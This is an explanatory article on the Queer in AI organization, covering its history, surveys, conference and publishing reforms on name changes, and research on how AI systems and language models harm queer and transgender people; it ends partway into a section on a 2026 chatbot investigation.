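# Queer in AI: community organizing and research on AI harms to queer people

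## Origins and organization since 2017

Queer in AI is a volunteer-run organization of queer researchers who work in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. It grew out of an informal meetup in 2017 at one of the field's largest conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Its volunteers run workshops and social events at AI conferences, help people pay for graduate school applications, lobby conferences and publishers to treat queer researchers better, and study how AI systems harm queer people.

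Most of the published record on the group comes from the group itself. The fullest account is a case study by Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), *Queer In AI*. Maria Pacheco, one of its authors, explained in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Queer in AI wins best paper* that the long author list includes everyone who had ever organized or volunteered for the group. The paper therefore draws on a great deal of inside knowledge, and its figures come from the organizers.

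Queer in AI's website defines "queer" as an umbrella term for people whose sexual orientation, romantic orientation or gender departs from the norm, including people who are still questioning. The norm here is to be heterosexual and cisgender (having a gender that matches the one assigned at birth). The longer label LGBTQIA+ covers the same people. The group's work also refers constantly to deadnaming, which is calling a transgender person by a former name without consent, and misgendering, which is referring to someone with words or pronouns for the wrong gender.

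### Affinity groups

Queer in AI is an affinity group, meaning a group of researchers who share an identity and hold events inside a larger conference. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Affinity Events*, Cintas, Sahni and colleagues (2026) describe the purpose as making members' work more visible, giving them room to discuss issues particular to their group, and drawing them into the wider NeurIPS community. Affinity workshops are less tied to a technical topic than ordinary workshops because they exist mainly to form a research community among the members. A typical day mixes talks and panels with posters or mentoring. The groups also hold socials, where people can meet without presenting work.

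Affinity groups in AI predate Queer in AI. Women in Machine Learning has run workshops since 2006, and Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI in 2017 to increase the presence of Black people in the field. By 2020, Black in AI had around 3,000 members and allies and had held more than ten workshops at major conferences, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021). Its NeurIPS workshop drew 2.6 times as many people in 2019 as in 2017. Seven affinity groups, including Black in AI and Queer in AI, held workshops at NeurIPS 2022, according to AIhub's *Affinity group round-up from NeurIPS 2022* (2022).

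### From a meetup to an organization

The 2017 meetup was a single in-person social. Queer in AI's own accounts and the AI Index both date the group's founding to 2018, which would fit if people met in 2017 and set up an organization the year after. The AI Index names the founders as William Agnew, Raphael Gontijo Lopes and Eva Breznik. Queer in AI's team page also calls Gontijo Lopes a co-founder, and it lists Natalia Bilenko, a data scientist, as a founding organizer, so the group of first organizers was probably a little larger.

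The first workshop took place in Montreal on 8 December 2018. Queer in AI (2018) advertised it as a satellite event in a hotel across the street from the convention center, with speakers, a panel on ethics, machine learning and queer issues, and a poster session for work by queer scientists. A mixer took place in a nearby bar two evenings earlier. The organizers asked people to sign up to an anonymous mailing list, which was sensible because many people in the community are not out to all of their colleagues.

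The group had a president and officers for its first two years, then dropped these positions. Ovalle and colleagues give several reasons. They call any attempt to speak for all queer people reductive, because queer people differ too much from one another for any person or committee to do so. Prominent queer organizers also attract targeted harassment, so holding a visible leadership post is a personal risk. Volunteers also often reported lacking time, outside support and recognition, so it made sense to spread the work over more people.

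The point about harassment seems the most specific to a queer organization, while the point about representation would apply to almost any identity group. Other affinity groups have drawn a different conclusion from the point about representation. Women in Machine Learning, for example, has a board of directors that selects the organizing committee for each year's workshop, according to its entry in the program of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026). People who run the decentralized version of Queer in AI gave these reasons for the change some years after it happened.

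The organizers set out three principles: decentralization, intersectionality and community-led initiatives. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism, sexism and poverty interact, so none can be understood alone. In community-led initiatives, the people affected set the questions and make the decisions, rather than only being consulted. The organizers see this arrangement as a case of participatory design, in which people design a system or institution together with those it affects.

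### How the structure works

The group operates mainly on Slack, a workplace chat service. At the time of the 2023 paper, it had 49 active channels, of which 45 were open to every member and four were for discussions involving personally identifiable information. Organizers plan events in the same channel where members introduce themselves and post memes or pictures of pets, and any member can read the planning and join in. Pacheco explained that people join the Slack by emailing the group a short introduction.

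Ovalle and colleagues counted more than 133,000 messages on the workspace, of which a little over 25,000, or roughly one in five, were in public channels. The total includes private messages between individuals. Public channels accounted for 57% of all message views, so a newcomer can follow a good deal of the organizing, though perhaps not all of the conversations that shape it.

Most people who help Queer in AI are volunteers. Those who have been active throughout the preceding year can become core organizers, who mentor newcomers, preserve institutional knowledge and deliberate on the rare decisions that cannot be discussed openly. The group also pays a few core organizers as contractors to do administrative work, under the title of diversity, equity and inclusion admin. Their terms are limited to one year to keep paid staff from becoming a permanent leadership, but the organizers concede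 that the tension between decentralization and hierarchy remains unresolved.

Queer in AI's parent body is oSTEM, a US nonprofit for LGBTQ+ people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It provides some of the group's money and controls how the group makes payments.

Queer in AI's organizers are mostly early in their careers. In a separate survey of organizers, graduate students were the largest group, and 70% of respondents said lack of time was a difficulty. Three quarters had joined to find community. Only a quarter had received recognition for the work from a boss or advisor.

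### Membership and events

By early 2023 the community had about 870 members in more than 47 countries, according to Ovalle and colleagues. They do not define a member, and in an interview about their paper Pacheco said the Slack had more than 500 people. The larger figure may include the mailing list, but neither source explains the difference. The map accompanying the country count shows where survey respondents came from originally, and many of them may live elsewhere.

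The count of events is more reliable because the organizers list each one by conference and year. Their list shows 13 workshops and 35 social events by the end of 2022.

| Year | Workshops | Social events |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | 1 |
| 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2 | 5 |
| 2020 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 3 | 10 |
| 2022 | 5 | 7 |

The pandemic had a lot to do with the increase from five socials in 2019 to eleven in 2020. All five in 2019 were in person, while nine of the eleven in 2020 were online, where events cost little and don't need anyone on site. The group also expanded from machine learning conferences to conferences on language processing, computer vision, robotics and information retrieval. Total attendance is known only as "hundreds of participants". Most events don't require sign-up, and when one does, the organizers delete the names right afterwards to protect attendees.

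### The community survey

Queer in AI surveys its community every year, partly because few other organizations collect data on the sexual orientation or gender identity of scientists. The organizers send the form to members over Slack and to everyone who attends a workshop or social, and they post it at the top of the group's website. Every question is optional. Respondents can stay anonymous, choose several answers on gender or orientation, and write in their own. Eight people, five of them transgender, put the survey together, and only a handful of organizers can see the raw responses. The published tables leave out exact numbers for any category with three people or fewer.

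The 2021–22 survey received 252 responses, almost five times as many as in 2018. Of the respondents, 77% named a lack of community as an obstacle to becoming an AI practitioner, and 74% named a lack of role models. In 2021, 67% experienced at least one safety incident.

"Safety incident" is a broad category here. The most common kinds were being the target of jokes or innuendo (47.9%), being deliberately ignored or excluded (43.6%), and being singled out as the resident authority because of one's identity (42.1%). More serious incidents were less common, but 23.6% of respondents had feared for their physical safety and 22.9% had received unsolicited physical contact. Among respondents living in countries that the organizers class as unsafe for queer people, 37.3% had feared for their safety.

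These percentages are based on only some of the 252 respondents. They are consistent with 140 answers overall and 51 for the unsafe countries. Many respondents may have skipped the question, or the table may cover only people who had experienced some incident, in which case the rates for the whole sample would be lower. Ovalle and colleagues do not specify which.

The sample is self-selected, and it is hard to guess in which direction this biases the results. People with bad experiences may be more likely to respond, but people who are not out, or who have left the field, are unlikely to be on the group's Slack. The survey can show that these problems exist, what forms they take, and which of them the group's programs should address first. It cannot give the rate of harassment among queer AI researchers in general, and it has no comparison group of researchers who are not queer. For that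 comparison, the authors cite a 2021 study of STEM professionals by Erin Cech and Tom Waidzunas, which found more harassment and more career limitations among queer people.

Comparing years is also risky because different people answered each survey and the sample more than doubled between them. In the 2020 survey, which had around 100 responses, the AI Index reported that 81.4% saw the lack of role models as an obstacle and 70.9% the lack of community. One figure then fell and the other rose, but large majorities chose each obstacle in both rounds. In 2020, more than 40% had also experienced discrimination or harassment as a queer person at work or school.

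On the page for Queer in AI's 2022 NeurIPS workshop, the organizers wrote that nearly 70% of queer scientists are not publicly out. The published tables in the case study give lower figures, even counting everyone who was not "completely out". These respondents made up about 58% of the total in 2020 and about 52% in 2021, when 47.7% were completely out.

The workshop page doesn't include the survey year or the wording of the question, and a difference in either might explain the gap. The table records whether people had told their peers, and a person can be out to every colleague without being out to the public. The 47.7% figure is safer to use because its year and question are known, although the percentages in that column imply only 132 answers.

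### The letter to the National Science Foundation

The group's organizers wrote to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American basic research and runs the national surveys of the STEM workforce. They criticized the agency for leaving LGBTQIA+ people out of its diversity mission, not studying the discrimination they face, and not asking about sexual orientation and gender identity in its workforce surveys. As evidence, they cited their own survey's finding that queer scientists do not feel comfortable or welcome at conferences and at work.

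Supporting a request for the NSF to collect data on queer people is probably the best use of a self-selected survey. Such a survey cannot measure the whole population, but it gives someone with a proper sampling frame a decent reason to do so. The request is somewhat awkward because Ovalle and colleagues warn elsewhere in the same paper that collecting more data on queer people exposes them to privacy risks and even violence. A few demographic details can identify someone in a small group. To address this, the organizers offered to help the NSF write the questions and protect the answers. They report no reply from the agency.

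### Conference events from 2024 to 2026

The workshops at NeurIPS continued after the period the case study covers. NeurIPS's 2024 *Queer in AI* page lists a program for 11 December that included a talk on designing technology for gender transition and a panel on participatory AI and data governance. In May 2025, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2025) edited a volume of research papers, *Proceedings of the Queer in AI Workshop*.

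In December 2025, Queer in AI was active in three countries. Its main workshop ran from nine to five on 4 December at NeurIPS in San Diego (NeurIPS, 2025), and Hafner (2025) opened it with a half-hour *Introduction to Queer in AI*. The NeurIPS announcement of that year's affinity events also lists a joint event in Mexico City, which Queer in AI organized with Latinx in ML and Women in ML (NeurIPS, 2025). The chairs of EurIPS, a European companion meeting in Copenhagen, accepted proposals from Queer in AI and two other groups (EurIPS, *Affinity workshops*, 2025).

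In 2018 the group rented a room across the street from NeurIPS. By 2025 its organizing overlapped in part with the conference's own. Sarthak Arora, who co-organized the group's NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and 2025, was also one of the conference's affinity chairs in 2025 and 2026.

The record for 2026 is less complete. At FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, three of the organizers of the workshop *Common Ground* (2026) listed Queer in AI as an affiliation. ICML's list of affinity events for July 2026 includes Women in Machine Learning, LatinX in AI, Muslims in ML and a group for the Global South, but not Queer in AI, which had held a workshop there every year from 2019 to 2022. The list does not cover socials, so Queer in AI may have held one.

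NeurIPS 2026 runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with official satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December, according to the October newsletter of NeurIPS (2026). In its call for affinity group events, NeurIPS (2026) set a deadline of 28 June for proposals and required organizers to sign an agreement on community guidelines and conduct. In a separate call for socials, NeurIPS (2026) named Queer in AI among the affinity groups whose organizers should apply through that route. This confirms that the conference still counts Queer in AI as an affinity group, but not that the group has an event on the program in any of the three cities.

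## Conference and publishing reforms since 2020

When AI conferences moved online at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, Queer in AI's organizers noticed several problems for queer attendees. According to Ovalle and colleagues, registration platforms required legal names, which could deadname transgender attendees. Few conferences encouraged people to show their pronouns, and some platforms could not display them. Chat software also blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian".

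Much of this probably happens because chat platforms often come with a blocklist that already includes these words, and conference staff can adopt it without reading it. Queer in AI raised the problems with individual conferences, and its volunteers wrote down their advice because others kept asking for it. *How to Make Virtual Conferences Queer-Friendly* (Pranav, Bleile and colleagues, 2021) is a guide for the people who run diversity and inclusion at conferences. Members and other affinity groups commented on several drafts, and volunteers have since translated the guide into 17 languages.

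### The conference guide

Queer in AI advises conferences to collect as little information as possible on registration forms. Attendees need each other's pronouns to refer to one another correctly, but organizers don't need to know anyone's gender to run a conference. In the group's survey, 92% of respondents who were not cisgender preferred entering pronouns to entering gender, though this was only about 40 people. The group says organizers who want gender statistics should make the question optional, explain its purpose, allow several answers, and keep only anonymous totals, and should not infer gender from pronouns.

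The guide's template has one question about pronouns and a separate one about what to print on the badge, since some people don't want to be out to every colleague. The sample wording is a bit muddled, because it says pronouns are used only for statistics just before it offers to display them.

A conference should ask for a legal name only when a document requires one, such as a visa letter or a reimbursement check. People partway through a name change may have different legal names on different documents, so a form with a single field for a legal name may not work for them.

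On chat platforms, organizers should review the blocklist, let people change their display names, and hide the member list of any queer channel, since a visible list could out people who join.

Pranav, Bleile and colleagues recommend that the code of conduct be easy to find and that it treat repeated, deliberate misgendering as a violation. They say someone should be available to take reports at all times, even after the conference ends. They also suggest a follow-up survey that asks about people's experiences without mentioning the "code of conduct", because some attendees may not relate to the term.

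The remaining advice is to pay speakers in proportion to their work, whatever their seniority, and to subsidize anything a person needs to take part. For an online event, that can include internet access or care for a dependent. Conferences should announce subsidies early.

### Adoption and pressure

Ovalle and colleagues write that Queer in AI helped revise the registration forms and diversity surveys at ICML, NeurIPS, and two language-processing conferences, NAACL and EMNLP. NAACL and EMNLP also set up procedures for name changes. The group also helped shape a feature that lets authors show their pronouns on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers.

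Some conferences resisted, which the organizers blame on bureaucratic inertia and lack of concern. At times they had to threaten to withdraw Queer in AI's events before anything changed. They don't name the conferences they threatened, so it's hard to tell how often the threats worked or what they achieved.

They also concede that the guide has seen "relatively modest adoption", but they don't compare registration forms from before and after 2021, which would show how modest. The guide also has gaps, since it mostly covers virtual events and has little on access for disabled people.

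### Why old names persist

The guide also covers publishing, where an old name is much harder to remove than from a badge. If a researcher changes her name and the publisher corrects her 2018 paper, every paper that cited it still has the old name in its reference list. The people who cited it also still have the old entry in their bibliography files and will probably reuse it.

In Social Science Space's *Publishers changing the names of trans people in their own work* (2021), a supporter of the new name-change policies warned that almost none of them committed to removing a former name from circulation. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society that publishes many conference proceedings, offers to correct papers that cite the renamed author's work, but it needs the consent of those papers' contact authors and cannot control copies held elsewhere.

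Google Scholar adds to the problem because authors can edit how a paper appears on their own profile but not on a co-author's. Pranav, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report in *Making a Name for Myself* that Queer in AI publicly asked Google in 2022 to fix its handling of names and received no response. They surveyed 36 researchers, most of whom had changed their names because of a gender transition. Of the 22 who tracked their citations, 18 still found their old name in recent papers after publishers had updated their records.

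The survey is small, and the team recruited partly through Queer in AI, to which several of them belong. They draw themes from it rather than statistics. It helps explain why the problem matters so much to transgender scholars. Anyone with a divided citation record loses credit, but a former name next to a current one can also out a transgender person. Ten respondents reported unwanted disclosure of their identity.

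### Name-change policies

*High level principles for name changes in publishing*, an article hosted by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), sets out five principles: accessibility, comprehensiveness, invisibility, expediency and systematic maintenance. Under these principles, authors should be able to change their names without legal documents. Publishers should quickly update the PDF, web page and citation data without announcing the change, and keep checking that the old name doesn't return.

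Invisibility is the most contentious of these because publishers usually attach a notice to any correction so that readers know the record has changed. Taylor & Francis's *Author name changes for published articles* describes a conflict between transparency for readers and privacy for authors, and concludes that a notice would be inappropriate because it would draw attention to the change. This seems right, since correction notices exist to warn readers about something that might affect their view of the research, and an author's former name doesn't affect the findings.

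Transgender scholars won name-change policies slowly. Advocates told Pranav, Gautam and colleagues that a first attempt at ACM in 2017–18 failed after a senior member harassed the person leading it. A new group drafted a policy over one weekend in September 2019. ACM rejected the draft, but in December it approved a compromise that required signed letters from co-authors.

Science Editor's *Annual Meeting Reports* names Tanenbaum, one of these scholars, as the policy's drafter and describes it as the first a major publisher issued publicly. ACM lacked the staff to carry it out. It processed requests one person at a time, and a single senior scholar's papers held up all later requests for six or seven months.

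Tanenbaum later built the Name Change Policy Working Group, which deserves most of the credit for change across academic publishing. Physics World, a source outside the movement, also attributes the new journal policies to the group in *Scientific journal publishers announce trans inclusive name change policies*. Queer in AI had a narrower role, working with the group to bring such policies to AI conferences.

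An early result was NAACL's *Citation Name Change Procedure* (2021). Researchers could email their former name to the publication chairs, who would search the final versions of accepted papers for it and ask the citing authors to correct it before publication. The chairs called this a stop-gap because researchers had to disclose the name they wanted to leave behind. The chairs also couldn't guarantee that the citing authors would comply.

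NAACL's parent body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), took longer to adopt a general policy on name changes. Its executive approved one on 12 December 2023, according to ACL's record of resolutions. The society needed separate rules because its online library, the ACL Anthology, ordinarily keeps the original PDF available beside the revised one (*Requesting Corrections*, 2025), which would let readers see the old name after a name change.

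### The citation checker

A name-change policy cannot stop other people from citing the old name, so Queer in AI developed a tool to catch such citations before publication. A Pranav added it to ACL pubcheck, a program that publication chairs at most ACL events use to check the format of accepted papers. ACL's description of the program gives the steps:

1. The program extracts the reference list from the paper's PDF.
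2. For each reference, it searches the ACL Anthology, DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and arXiv (a repository of research papers) for a close match to the title.
3. It compares the authors in the reference with the authors in the matching record.
4. If they differ, it warns the user and links to the record.

In an invented example, a reference lists "Learning to Parse River Names" by Daniel Moreau and Priya Nair. Moreau has since changed her first name to Claire, and the ACL Anthology has corrected the paper. The checker finds the title, detects that "Daniel Moreau" doesn't match "Claire Moreau", and prompts the user to update the reference. The warning doesn't mention the name change, because a message with both names would out her.

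Suppose Moreau also wrote a workshop paper that appears only in DBLP, still under the name Daniel. A reference to Daniel Moreau matches the database, so the checker gives no warning. A colleague who cites Claire Moreau would get a warning with a link to the outdated record. ACL tells users to ignore warnings when they believe their citation is correct, but someone who doesn't know Moreau might well change the name to Daniel. The checker therefore depends on authors first getting their records corrected.

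### Evidence on deadnaming

Pranav, Gautam and colleagues used a similar method to measure the problem. They checked the reference lists of 106,410 papers from AI conferences against the same three databases. Annotators then examined a sample of 3,000 mismatches and marked those that looked like deadnaming.

| Year of citing paper | Deadnaming citations per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 25.3 |
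| 2020 | 14.7 |
| 2021 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 2.5 |

The error rate fell 92% from 2019 to 2024, which the team attributes to new policies, citation checks and Queer in AI's advocacy. Part of the fall may come from the method. A 2019 paper may have cited someone by a name that was correct at the time. If that person changed their name in 2022 and the databases now list the new one, the citation counts as an error. Older papers have had more time for this to happen, so newer papers would show a lower error rate even if nobody had become more careful.

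This probably doesn't account for the whole decline. If people changed their names at a steady rate, the 2019 rate should be roughly one and a half times the 2021 rate, but the measured rate was almost five times as high. The table may be based on few cases, though. Annotators classed 1.5% of 2,738 valid mismatches as deadnaming, or about 41 cases. If the yearly rates come from that sample, the rise in 2025 could be noise.

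The team also compared conferences whose name-change policies were easy to find and use with conferences that lacked such policies. The first group had 899 citation errors of all kinds per 1,000 papers and the second had 996. This is weak evidence that policies help, because most of the errors were typos, nicknames and mangled compound names, which a name-change policy doesn't address. The difference also fell just short of statistical significance when the team compared whole conferences, with only four in each group (p = 0.057).

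### Publishing in 2025 and 2026

Name-change policies remain uneven across publishers. Pranav, Gautam and colleagues found that NeurIPS and the ACL Anthology let authors start a name change without a co-author's approval or a public explanation, while AAAI, ICLR and ICML, three other large AI conferences, published no visible information about name changes. Half of the survey respondents didn't know whether publishers in their field had a policy. Reported waits were about two weeks at the ACL Anthology, six to nine months at ACM and more than two years at the journal PLOS One, though no more than four people reported on each.

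Since January 2026, ACL Anthology staff have been able to link several versions of a name to one person (*New Author System in the ACL Anthology*, 2026). This helps authors who have lost credit, but it doesn't remove an old name from a paper. According to *Names in the ACL Anthology* (2026), the name on the website should match the name in the PDF, so the PDF has to change too.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL conferences, still encourages authors to run the citation checker ACL pubcheck. Pranav, Gautam and colleagues have released a new open-source checker that any publisher can adopt. The new checker may be needed more as researchers use language models to write their reference lists, since these models learned from years of papers containing authors' old names. One interviewee had noticed deadnaming increase again and blamed this practice.

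### Who feels welcome, and who can attend

Queer in AI members surveyed in 2022 gave AI conferences an average of 3.38 out of 5 for how welcome they felt. Queer attendees gave the group's own workshops 4.16, and about 47% chose the top score.

The gap of 0.78 doesn't measure the workshops' effect. People at a queer workshop chose to attend, and those who disliked an earlier one may have stayed away. The two averages may also come from different people. Even if the same people gave both scores, it would not be surprising if they felt more at ease among other queer researchers. A better test would be whether people who attend a workshop feel more welcome at the rest of the conference than similar people who don't.

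Neither score includes people who couldn't attend. Ovalle and colleagues report that 88% of members who missed conferences for lack of money were Black, Indigenous, people of color, transgender, neurodivergent or disabled. These categories cover much of the membership, so the figure means little without the same percentage for all members.

EMNLP's diversity committee wrote in *On increasing diversity and equity in our *CL conferences* (2023) that three recent conferences had lacked the funds to support everyone who needed help. The committee had to pay ACL back for the registration fees it waived, and many recipients struggled to pay for flights up front. Queer in AI covers some costs itself and spent $6,941 on travel and registration in 2022, but its organizers told Pranav, Gautam and colleagues that it had lost sponsors because of the political climate in the United States.

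### EMNLP 2022 in Abu Dhabi

Money can't remove the risk that a host country's laws pose to some attendees. EMNLP met in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates, in December 2022. In *EMNLP 2022 will be held December 7-11 in Abu Dhabi*, ACL presented the city as among the safest in the world, with a culture of "mutual tolerance and privacy".

Ovalle and colleagues write that the conference asked Queer in AI to approve its safety measures, and that the group refused. They call the request predatory, meaning that it included a marginalized group on terms that mainly served the conference. They give two reasons in a footnote. One is that the conference operated in "a different domain of power for trans people", which probably means that the danger came from the state and that a conference's safety measures could do little about it. The other is that approval would have meant speaking for the whole queer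 community, which the group had already decided nobody could do.

EMNLP's blog post *LGBTQ+ Visitor Considerations* records the organizers' side. Its main author, a cisgender gay man who had lived in the UAE for almost a decade, wrote that the country had no federal laws specific to LGBTQ+ people and that Abu Dhabi's additional prohibitions were almost never invoked. He also mentioned a law under which men who disguise themselves as women could be imprisoned for up to a year. He warned that border officials could turn away transgender people whose documents didn't match their appearance, and advised those without updated documents to attend online, which he called "grossly unfair".

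This advice largely supports the group's first reason, since Queer in AI could hardly approve the safety measures on behalf of people whom the conference was advising to stay away. Online attendance was a poor substitute because EMNLP's own diversity committee described the online fees as very high. The post also came late, on 4 October according to EMNLP's *Conference Blog* (2022), almost a month after the regular submission deadline for WiNLP's affinity workshop at the conference (*Sixth Widening NLP Workshop at EMNLP 2022*).

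The author's best argument is that international events help change attitudes in host countries. Avoiding such countries also disadvantages researchers who live there, some of whom can't easily get visas for Europe or North America. But Queer in AI could accept this argument for holding the conference in Abu Dhabi and still decline to vouch for the safety measures. The post doesn't mention the request to the group, so the only account of that exchange comes from Queer in AI.

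There is little sign that the dispute led to formal rules on host countries. ACL lists policies on name changes and harassment, but none with a title about conference locations. NeurIPS does give attendees a choice of country in 2026, with sites in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. All three are in wealthy countries, so this may not help researchers who can't afford the trip or get a visa.

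## Research on harms to queer people since 2021

Queer in AI's organizers have published a few papers in the group's name. Members have written many more through their universities and employers, and other researchers present their work at the group's workshops. Only the papers in the group's name represent Queer in AI's positions, and even those reflect the views of the organizers who wrote them, since the group holds that nobody can speak for all queer people.

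Much of this research has trouble using the standard tests for unfairness in an AI system, because those tests need data on who belongs to which group, and that data mostly doesn't exist for queer people.

### Fairness without group labels

Group fairness in its simplest form asks a system to select people from two groups at the same rate:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software picks who gets an interview. A hundred of the applicants are queer, but only 30 have said so.

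| Applicants | Number | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not queer | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Queer, disclosed | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Queer, undisclosed | 70 | 21 | 30% |

The software selects 36% of the queer applicants and 50% of everyone else, so the true gap is 14 percentage points. An auditor who relies on what people disclosed would find that it selects 50% of the 30 openly queer applicants and 48.6% of the other 970, so queer applicants would seem to do slightly better.

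Software can disadvantage queer people even if it has no record that they are queer. For example, it might mark down gaps in a work history, and people who hide their sexuality might have more gaps because they leave hostile jobs more often. Learning that 70 of the 970 were queer also wouldn't help the auditor much without knowing which ones. The selection rate for all queer applicants could be anything from 15%, if the software rejected all 70, to 85%, if it selected them all.

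Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, call sexual orientation and gender identity "unobserved characteristics", meaning traits that are usually missing from data and often impossible to measure. They worked at DeepMind, but one of them, Jackie Kay, also co-wrote Queer in AI's case study, so this counts as a member's paper. They write that the data may be missing because researchers don't think to ask, because the law or the risk of persecution prevents people from answering, or because a person's identity can change or fit no category. They also warn that people who disclose these traits may be only a fraction of the community, so estimates based on them are biased.

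Collecting more data isn't a simple remedy because it risks outing people, which also complicated the group's request to the National Science Foundation. Removing names isn't enough to prevent this. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021), a submission in Queer in AI's name, cites an estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together probably uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States. Guessing who is queer from other data can also out people.

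Tomasev and colleagues point to methods that don't need group labels. One limits how badly a system can perform for any group above a certain size, whoever is in it. This might protect the 70 applicants in the example, but only if the designer sets the minimum size low enough. Another requires the system to treat similar people similarly, but someone has to define "similar", and a definition that includes gaps in a work history would recreate the original problem.

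In the organizers' 2023 case study, Ovalle and colleagues object that computational methods generally treat queer identities as discrete and static, which would be a problem even with complete data.

### Filters, pronouns and faces

Developers filter web text before they train language models on it, and a crude filter can remove a lot of ordinary writing about queer people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, examined one such filter, a blocklist that the creators of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus had used to remove offensive web pages from their collection. Two of the paper's authors, Maarten Sap and William Agnew, also co-wrote Queer in AI's case study.

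The team sampled 100,000 of the removed documents and grouped them by content. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The filter therefore removed ordinary writing along with offensive or sexual text, much as conference chat software did when it blocked the word "lesbian". A model trained on the filtered data would see fewer ordinary uses of these words.

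Language models also have trouble with pronouns that are rare in their training data. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) began with a survey of 19 non-binary people with some knowledge of AI. For each of three common language tasks, more than 84% could think of a harm to non-binary people. One example was software that reads "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team. They scored the most goals" and links "they" to the team. All but two respondents were white, and the researchers treated the survey mainly as a trial of its questions. Co-author Arjun Subramonian listed Queer in AI as an affiliation.

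The team counted 15 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia but only 4,500 of "xe", a pronoun that some non-binary people use. Most of the uses of "xe" referred to a company called Xe. The team then tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on pairs of sentences about people, using 919 mostly unisex names. The first sentence in each pair contained a possessive pronoun, such as "their", and BERT had to fill in the matching pronoun in the second.

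| Pronoun in the first sentence | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| his | he | 86.1% |
| her | she | 78.5% |
| their | they | 52.1% |
| xir | xe | 0% |
| zir | ze | 0% |

The zero scores for "xe" and "ze" are a little misleading because neither word was in BERT's vocabulary, so it had almost no chance of producing them. The result for "they" is more informative because that word was in its vocabulary, yet BERT still got it wrong almost half the time, even though the previous sentence implied the answer.

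The third harm comes from systems built to detect sexuality. In 2017, researchers at Stanford trained a model on 35,326 facial images to guess people's sexual orientation and reported high accuracy. Tomasev and colleagues write that critics have since found flaws in the method that discredit this result. For instance, such a model might pick up on hairstyle, makeup or pose.

Even an accurate model would make many mistakes when applied to a whole population. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 are gay and that a model classifies 80% of gay people and 80% of straight people correctly. It would flag 40 gay people and 190 straight people, so more than four in five of those it flagged would be straight. A government that punishes homosexuality might target everyone the model flagged, despite these errors.

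### Newer language models

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the training stages that turn a base model into a chatbot reduce bias against transgender and non-binary people. Developers first train the model on sample answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is one method for doing this. Anaelia Ovalle also co-wrote Queer in AI's case study, but this research came from Meta and the University of California, Los Angeles.

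The team gave 16 models 90,000 prompts to continue, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier rated how negatively each continuation portrayed the person. The figures below are the percentage-point gap in negative portrayals between transgender or non-binary people and people with binary genders.

| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
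| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

SFT followed by DPO widened the gap for three of the four base models. The paper reports that DPO alone significantly reduced the gap for three of the four, but its figures support this only for the two Pythia models. The gap barely changed for Llama 7B and more than doubled for Llama 13B.

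The training data may be the cause, because some examples contain insults or sexual material meant to teach a model to refuse. DPO uses both the preferred and the rejected answer, but SFT uses only the preferred one, so the model may learn to repeat the offensive content. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The classifier is also imprecise, because it can mark both an insult and a realistic story about rejection as negative.

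A second test avoided this problem by looking at what the training rewarded. The team took 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing statements, one about transgender or non-binary people and the other about people with a binary gender. For each statement they calculated

r = log(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

A higher r means DPO made the statement more likely. An unbiased model would favor each statement in a pair about half the time. Seven of the eight DPO models favored the statement about transgender or non-binary people significantly more often than that, and Llama 13B with both stages did so 91.5% of the time.

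These are small open models from 2023, so the chatbots people use in 2026 may behave quite differently. *Gender trouble in language models*, by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, found related problems in 16 language models. The researchers tested the models for associations between gender and 110 illnesses, and many linked mental illness with trans and gender-diverse identities.

The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* tested two popular language models on real questions about trans identity from Quora. The researchers, who judged the answers using their own knowledge of the trans community, found supportive answers even to very transphobic questions, but also some highly transphobic answers.

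Northeastern University (2026), reporting on what seems to be the same work, emphasized the failures more. DeVito, the researcher it interviewed, worried that ChatGPT and Llama present settled science as having several sides. That criticism is strong for questions of fact, such as how satisfied patients are with gender-affirming procedures, but harder to apply to questions of policy, where listing several views may be reasonable.

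### The QueerAF investigation

In October 2026, QueerAF, a nonprofit queer news publisher, tested newer chatbots with the researcher Chloe Turner. Parsons (2026) reports in *Trans people framed as medical or legal issues* that they asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT 168 questions each. According to the headline, 94% of the 504 responses framed trans people as medical or legal issues.

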